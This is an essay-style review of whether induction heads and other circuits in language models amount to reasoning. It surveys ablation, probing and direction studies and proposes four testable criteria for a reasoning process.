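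In the ordinary model, the experiment also reproduced the sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues found in their measure of in-context learning. But the jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict. It therefore seems to have come mostly from the model learning to copy, which has a large effect on the loss because so much text repeats itself.

Şahin and colleagues didn't eliminate induction completely. One strong head remained, and a weaker form of induction may be enough to help a model develop other abilities. In a stricter version, which also ignored tokens that merely resembled a repetition, average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9 percent. This drop is hard to interpret because the stricter version discarded more than half the training tokens, including some with useful information unrelated to copying. The main results come from one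 training run, although two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The results are good evidence that a model can learn short tasks from examples without the usual rapid formation of induction heads, but they don't cover longer reasoning.

How a model gets its layers also affects how much it uses induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models based on the same 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter design. One had all its layers from the start, another began with four layers and grew by copying blocks of them, and a third ran a block of eight layers twice. Ablating induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. But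 in all three models, ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did.

### From induction heads to reasoning that grows with scale

The grown model was also about seven percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model at school mathematics when given eight examples. This doesn't establish that induction heads help with reasoning, because Kapl and colleagues measured the effect of ablation on 19 short tasks and on ordinary text, not on the mathematics problems. Growing a model by copying layers also changes many other things, any of which could explain the better results.

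Research on heads that matter for reasoning hasn't closed this gap. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied models of 4 to 14 billion parameters that write out deductions from a list of facts and rules. The models were least certain when they had to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule. For each decision, about 3 percent of the heads accounted for most of the effect. Ablating these heads sharply reduced accuracy on two standard tests of deduction, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. Nguyen and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the decisions, not by their induction scores. Some may be induction heads, since choosing a rule requires matching a known fact with an earlier condition, but their effect on deduction doesn't establish that they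 are.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. Removing heads that combine information into something new reduced accuracy on multi-step problems faster than removing heads that mainly preserve information or pass it on. An induction head that copies "Okafor" forward seems to belong to the second group. A model may well need such heads to bring premises together, but another component then has to draw the conclusion.

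The claim that induction heads contribute more in larger models has the least support. Olsson and colleagues' results count against it, since a two-layer model had roughly the same in-context learning score as one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted better throughout, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, where there is little to copy. Olsson and colleagues add that the same reduction in loss may be harder to achieve when the loss is already lower. The constant score therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism stays the same, but it gives no sign that the ability grows.

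Yin and Steinhardt found, by contrast, that the heads that specialise in induction mattered less for few-shot learning in larger models, although induction scores were similar across model sizes. Even on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the lead of induction heads over function-vector heads shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt's largest models had only about seven billion parameters, so the trend might not continue. Still, no measurement supports the expectation that reasoning will grow with scale because induction heads do.

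A more charitable reading is that Murfet meant induction heads as an early example of what training can produce, and expected larger models to develop other, more powerful circuits with general rules. This claim doesn't require induction heads to remain important, and it fits well with the symbol abstraction heads that newer models have and GPT-2 mostly lacks. But then the later circuits support the prediction, and induction heads only make it more plausible that such circuits would form. The 2022 discovery gave only one example from which to predict what larger models would do. HAPAX also casts doubt on whether the simple heads are a necessary step towards the more abstract ones.

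## Which definition of reasoning makes circuit findings relevant

Murfet saw induction heads as evidence of "internal computations resembling reasoning", and Segerie compared them to regex. Both were talking about how a model arrives at its predictions. Many people who ask whether language models reason are asking about something else, such as how good the answers are or whether a thinker produces them. The same circuit can therefore be strong evidence under one definition and almost irrelevant under another.

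### Reasoning as results

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, defines reasoning by what a system produces. On this definition, a system reasons if it regularly draws reasonably good conclusions across many subjects, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", whether or not it has intentions or any contact with the world. Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, which Rothschild calls cogent, though not particularly sophisticated. Results have since become more impressive, and Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are increasingly good at advanced competition mathematics, which requires valid step-by-step proofs.

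If reasoning means producing results like these, circuit findings can explain how a model reasons but can't show that it doesn't. If researchers found that every line of such a proof depended on induction heads, the proof would still be correct, so by this definition the model would still have reasoned. A model that always gave wrong answers would not count as reasoning, even if it had a circuit for modus ponens.

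Rothschild does add one condition about method, that the system must go beyond "pure memorization or its near equivalent". Without this condition, Block's lookup table would count as a reasoner. Rothschild thinks language models easily meet it, because they would fail only if the prompt and the reply had appeared together in the training data, and no training data could cover everything people ask. An induction head also meets the condition, since it takes "Okafor" from the prompt. The head still falls short of Rothschild's definition because it draws only one sort of conclusion, while the whole model draws many.

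Results can also mislead about what a system can do. Millière and Buckner point out that models that can solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. They compare this with psychologists' distinction between performance (how someone does on a test) and competence (the underlying ability). Anyone who concludes from such a failure that the model never understood the riddle is no longer judging it by results alone.

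### Reasoning as a process

If reasoning is a particular kind of process, two systems can give identical answers even though only one of them is reasoning. Researchers then have to examine how each system computes its answers, and what they find can be evidence for or against reasoning.

Nagar and Tan (2026) used a definition of this kind in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*. They trained three small language models on tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning, which rewards good moves. The trained models found the best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and setup, compared with at most 8 percent before training in the same answer format. A good score doesn't show how a model chooses its moves, because tic-tac-toe has so few positions that a lookup table could play it perfectly.

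Nagar and Tan therefore asked whether the models represented strategic ideas, such as a threat that a player must block, or the symmetry between boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. For the best model, they measured how clearly different types of boards separated along the main axis of a map of its internal vectors. At a middle layer, the score for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training. The score for the strategic situation rose only from 82 to 194, and the score for symmetry fell from 26 to 12. They concluded that the models had mainly learned to make better use of what the prompt already stated.

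The map is fairly weak evidence, because an idea can affect a model's moves without dominating its vectors. Nagar and Tan found that training neither added nor removed information about these ideas. The models' moves are stronger evidence. On pairs of symmetrical boards, the models chose corresponding moves only about 57 percent of the time, whether or not they had seen boards of that group in training. A more direct test would be to alter a model's internal record of a threat and check whether the model stops blocking it.

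Not every process definition is one that an attention circuit could meet. Nwadike and colleagues, who define reasoning as a search that ends when a condition is met, write the search as a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, each state helps determine which operation f comes next, and the search stops at the first state that satisfies the stopping condition. The number of steps, k, therefore depends on the problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep adding steps while it computes a single token. It can add more only by writing intermediate results and reading them again. Even a circuit that takes 16 hops in six layers fails this definition, because it can't take a seventeenth when the problem needs one.

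An induction head could still perform one step of such a search. Maltoni and Ferrara's small model comes fairly close to searching, since it writes out a chain of implications and stops when no rule continues it. But it never has to choose between paths, as a search normally does.

Both sides of the 2023 exchange relied on a process definition of reasoning, although neither stated one. The comparison with regex is about method, so it would be irrelevant if only results mattered.

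### Reasoning as something a thinker does

On the most demanding accounts, only a thinker can reason. According to Millière and Buckner, these accounts treat reasoning as an active change of mind, in which a person forms, revises or gives up beliefs and intentions because of others that she holds as reasons. Boghossian's taking condition is part of one such account. If language models have no beliefs, then they don't reason on these accounts, whatever circuits they contain.

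Circuit research could still help establish whether models have anything like beliefs. Millière and Buckner report four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like state inside a model: it should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be readable by the same method across subjects, and guide what the model writes. Current methods fall short of this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal vectors. The classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they had probably learned to recognise something other than truth.

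Even if a model had beliefs, an induction head would be only part of the system that held them, and a part can make inferences that the whole does not. In human vision, for example, the flat image on the retina fits many scenes, so the visual system has to infer which one is there, while the person just sees a cup on a table. Gottlieb and colleagues warn that playing chess or writing code may likewise require inferences that a component of a language model makes but the model does not.

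Finding that induction heads copy doesn't show that the model only copies, just as proving that they infer wouldn't show that the model infers. People draw conclusions even though no single nerve cell does, so a model built from parts that only copy might still reason.

To connect a head's operation to the model's, researchers need to know what the rest of the model does with the result. They can begin by ablating the head to see whether the model's answers depend on it, but that isn't enough, since a person's answers depend on the visual system too. The connection would be closer if other components could combine the head's result with other information, use it for more than one purpose, and reject it when there is evidence against it. People can do this with what they see. For example, someone who has measured two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer but concludes that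 they are equal.

The text with the retracted surname would make a good test. After "I was wrong to write Lena Okafor", the idealised head promotes "Okafor" even more strongly. If the whole model still predicts "Marsh", and researchers can find the components that override the head, then the head's output is something like a provisional answer. If the model predicts "Okafor" because nothing overrides the head, then the head's output determines the prediction, even though the retraction is a reason against it.

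### Four criteria and how to test them

A process definition is useful for studying circuits only if each part of it corresponds to an experiment. The following criteria are the author's synthesis, drawn from the philosophical accounts and the experiments on roles and chaining:

1. The rule is content-independent. To test this, swap in new tokens and see whether the answer changes to match.
2. The circuit represents an intermediate result and uses it. Replace that result inside the model and see whether the answer changes as predicted.
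3. Results feed further steps. Change the result of one step and see whether the next step changes accordingly.
4. The circuit withholds the step when the context gives a reason against it. Leave the evidence in place, add a reason to disregard it, and see whether the circuit contributes less to the prediction.

The second test needs care, because a model can contain information that it never uses. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how to address this. Researchers first train a simple classifier to read from the model's vectors whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Then they erase this information and check whether the model starts to make mistakes with verbs. Errors can provide further evidence, such as when the model gives a singular subject a plural verb and the classifier reads "plural" from its vectors. If changing the vectors to "singular" corrects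 the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. A circuit that passes this stricter test has a state that can be wrong, which distinguishes it from a mere link in a causal chain.

Nwadike and colleagues propose a similar test for reasoning that a model writes out. If a written step matters, changing it should change the answer in a predictable way. If the answer stays the same, the written steps are weak evidence of how the model reached it. Written steps can be misleading. Millière and Buckner report that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or even nonsensical steps.

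Boghossian requires a reasoner to take its premises to support its conclusion. The fourth criterion replaces this with a requirement that is easier to test. The circuit only has to respond to reasons against the step, which may reach it through other components.

In the table, "untested" means that the main studies of the circuit don't report the relevant experiment:

| Criterion | Lookup table | Ordinary induction head | k-hop circuit | Symbolic induction circuit |
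|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-independent rule | No, each case needs its own entry | Largely yes, including random tokens | Yes for new strings of the same four letters; untested on new letters | Largely yes, though some heads also carry information about tokens |
| Represents and uses an intermediate result | No | Yes in the idealised circuit; only partly confirmed in trained models | Yes in the theoretical construction; untested in trained models | Yes, patching a role changes the answer as predicted |
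| Results feed further steps | No | Not by itself, though the token it promotes can start the next step | Yes in the construction; attention patterns suggest it in trained models | Yes, the role guides the retrieval of a token; longer chains untested |
| Withholds the step when there is reason to | No step to withhold | No in the idealised circuit; untested in trained models | Untested | Untested |

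Block's machine shows why researchers have to run these tests on a system's internals. If the judge took back an earlier remark, the machine would respond sensibly, because its programmers would have recorded a sensible response. Its behavior would seem to meet the fourth criterion, although it takes no step that it could withhold.

The symbolic induction circuit has the best experimental support, mainly because Yang et al. and Wessel intervened directly on the roles. The k-hop circuit would do better on chaining, but the evidence for most of its entries is a mathematical construction and attention patterns. A two-hop chain that Guo et al. studied in a small model has somewhat better support because they worked out how each layer contributed.

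The last row has the largest gap. The adaptive heads that Saanum and colleagues found choose between earlier cases by context, but this is different from giving up a conclusion after being told that the evidence is bad. Researchers could test the symbolic circuit with a prompt that gives several ABA examples, then states that the examples contain a mistake and that the third item should repeat the second. They could then measure whether the symbolic induction heads still carry the role "first item". If they do and the model answers correctly, a different component has overridden their output.

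### Sorting programs and people

One objection is that an ordinary sorting program would pass most of these tests. Given 5, 2, 4, a simple one swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which gives 2, 5, 4 and then 2, 4, 5. It works on any numbers and stores an intermediate list that it uses in its next step. If someone changed that list to 2, 5, 1, the program would end with 1, 2, 5, as predicted. Millière and Buckner note that rules of this kind are typical of classical computer programs, and few people would say that these programs reason.

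The program does fail the fourth test. If a note beside the list says that the 4 is a misprint, the program sorts the 4 anyway. A programmer could add a rule for notes about misprints, but the program still would not respond to a reason that nobody had anticipated. The degree to which a system meets the criterion therefore depends on how many kinds of reasons it can respond to.

This reply doesn't fully remove the objection, because the first three criteria still describe sorting as well as they describe reasoning. One could also require, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, that the rule be a logical one that leads from truths to truths. Sorting would fail this condition, because a sorted list doesn't follow from the original list as a conclusion follows from premises. But to apply the condition to a circuit, researchers would have to know what its states represent, which the four tests can't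 establish by themselves. The criteria can rule out a lookup table, but they are better treated as conditions that a reasoning process should meet than as a complete definition, because passing them doesn't prove that a system reasons.

The opposite objection is that people would fail. In the Wason selection task, a standard psychology experiment, people see four cards, for example E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right cards are E and 7, but many people choose others. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over a certain age. The logic is the same, so their success depends on the content. Millière and Buckner report that language models show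 similar effects and tend to be less confident on the problems that take people longer.

This is compatible with the first criterion, which only requires a content-independent rule in the process that produces a particular conclusion. A person's performance as a whole can still depend on content. People seem to have both such rules and associations tied to particular content, and the associations can help or interfere. Someone who works out the version with letters and numbers step by step meets the criterion, even if they could have answered the bar version at once from experience.

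The criterion implies that a person who solves only the version about drinking didn't reason if familiarity with bars produced the answer, although most people would say they did. Those who accept Buckner's account of the simplest inferences would therefore drop the first criterion and keep the others. They would also have to rate the adaptive induction heads above the basic one, since sensitivity to context would count in a head's favour.

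### How the examples decide what researchers find

Some researchers have tried to find reasoning in a model without first defining the process. They collect questions that require reasoning and questions that require memory, then look for a difference in the model's internal vectors. What counts as reasoning therefore depends on which questions they choose.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took this approach with four language models. (This is not the group that studied short proofs in *A Implies B*.) At each layer, they calculated a direction by subtracting one average vector from another:

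direction = average over reasoning questions − average over memory questions

The direction affects what a model does. When Hong and colleagues added it to Llama-3-8B's vectors, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 49.0 to 53.1 percent. When they weakened it, the models' accuracy fell more on versions of these problems with altered details than on the originals. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the originals but had to work out the altered ones.

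Whether the direction represents reasoning in general depends on the labels. Hong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate a large set of exam questions from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.5 as reasoning. They instructed it to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages and 0.3 for each calculation, and to score "the inference of humanities knowledge" at 0, the same as factual recall. In the sample ratings, a question about putting four numbers in order was rated 0.95. A question about a building owner's legal liability was rated 0.35 and so counted as memory, even though the rating came with a comment that the question required several steps of reasoning.

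With these labels, a direction that represented "this question involves calculation" would separate the two groups very well. It would also correlate strongly with GPT-4o's ratings, as the direction in Llama-3-8B did (0.84). The instructions did mention deductions as a sign of reasoning, but the ABA task contains no numbers or calculations and would earn none of the listed points. A circuit that mattered only for such tasks might well be classified as memory.

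Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much wording contributes to the separation between 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. A single direction in the model's vectors separated the two groups perfectly. But a classifier that saw only which words each question contained was right 96 percent of the time. When comparing one question from each group, it ranked them correctly about 99 percent of the time. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these groups of tasks, not as a general axis of reasoning. In a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning, a direction still separated the two groups perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the original was only 0.45.

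Pairing recall and reasoning prompts more closely doesn't help if the labels are doubtful. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) used 30 prompts of each kind, some paired about the same facts. "What is the capital of France?" counts as recall. In the matching reasoning prompt, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. It could answer by combining the two statements, but it could also recall that Paris is in Europe or copy the only continent in the prompt.

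Fartale and colleagues report that disabling the components they had linked to recall reduced accuracy by 15 percent on recall and 2 percent on reasoning, while disabling those linked to reasoning had roughly the reverse effect. With 30 prompts of each kind, a loss of 15 percentage points is only four or five answers. They conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones reasoning, but the layers that most consistently favoured reasoning in their checks were 1, 2 and 18. They also claim the pattern holds in three model families, but describe experiments on only one model.

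A study's design can also guarantee a negative result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems from three published tests. They counted one test as deductive, one as inductive and one as abductive, meaning it asks for the best explanation of some observations. A simple classifier told the three apart perfectly from the model's vectors. The researchers then removed everything in the vectors that they could predict from the number of answer options, the length of the response and the name of the test, which also determined the reasoning label. The classifier's accuracy fell to 33.5 percent, which is chance level, and they concluded that the differences came entirely from the format.

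But each type of problem came from its own test, so the test's name gave the same information as the type. Suppose the deductive problems average 5 along some direction and the inductive ones average 1. Subtracting what the name predicts moves both averages to about 0, leaving the classifier nothing to use. This would happen even if the model reasoned about the two in completely different ways. The experiment is good evidence that nobody can tell format from reasoning with such data, but no evidence that the model reasons in the same way throughout. Sahoo and colleagues also found that pushing the model's vectors from one type towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions. That result doesn't depend on the subtraction, but it shows only that this direction doesn't control the type of reasoning.

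Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by using paired ABA and ABB prompts that differed only in the role of the answer, so neither vocabulary nor format could explain the effect of patching. Researchers could separate reasoning from memory in a similar way by training a small model on invented families. For half of the families, the training text would state who the grandmother is, and for the other half it would state only the two facts that imply it. Every test question would have the same wording, so whether it was labeled reasoning or memory would depend only on what the model had read.

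### What philosophy can add

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that interpretability research often depends on unexamined concepts, and that philosophers have tools for examining them. One of these tools is the distinction between a representation's vehicle, the thing inside the system that carries information, and its content, what the information is about. Researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in a model's vectors and sometimes a property of the text, such as positive sentiment.

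"Reasoning direction" is ambiguous in a similar way. The vehicle is a direction in the residual stream, and its content might be that the question calls for calculation. Strengthening the direction could then improve a model's mathematics by making other components calculate more. The direction would represent a need for reasoning without being part of the reasoning, much as a sign that reads "exam in progress" is not part of the exam. To find out whether this is the case, researchers need both experiments on what the direction does and a view about what gives a representation its content.

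Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain a nerve cell's firing by the channels in its membrane and an animal's behavior by the activity of many nerve cells, and neither level is more real than the other. Some methods for dividing a model's vectors into features produce more or fewer features depending on the researchers' settings, and Williams and colleagues doubt that one of these divisions has to be correct. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the model does.

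This argument removes part of the disagreement about induction heads. "The head copies a token" and "the circuit applies a rule to a new case" can both be true, because they describe different levels. A retrieval head only copies "ks", but the three-stage circuit it belongs to determines which item to copy. But the argument doesn't make every description equally good. Someone who describes the ordinary two-head circuit as inferring still has to show that this description predicts something "match and copy" doesn't.

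All four tests can be run without defining "reasoning", because what they measure doesn't depend on what people call it. But studies that sort questions into reasoning and memory need a definition to do the sorting. Hong and colleagues included one in their instructions to GPT-4o, and by that definition a lawyer who works through a question of liability is relying mostly on memory.
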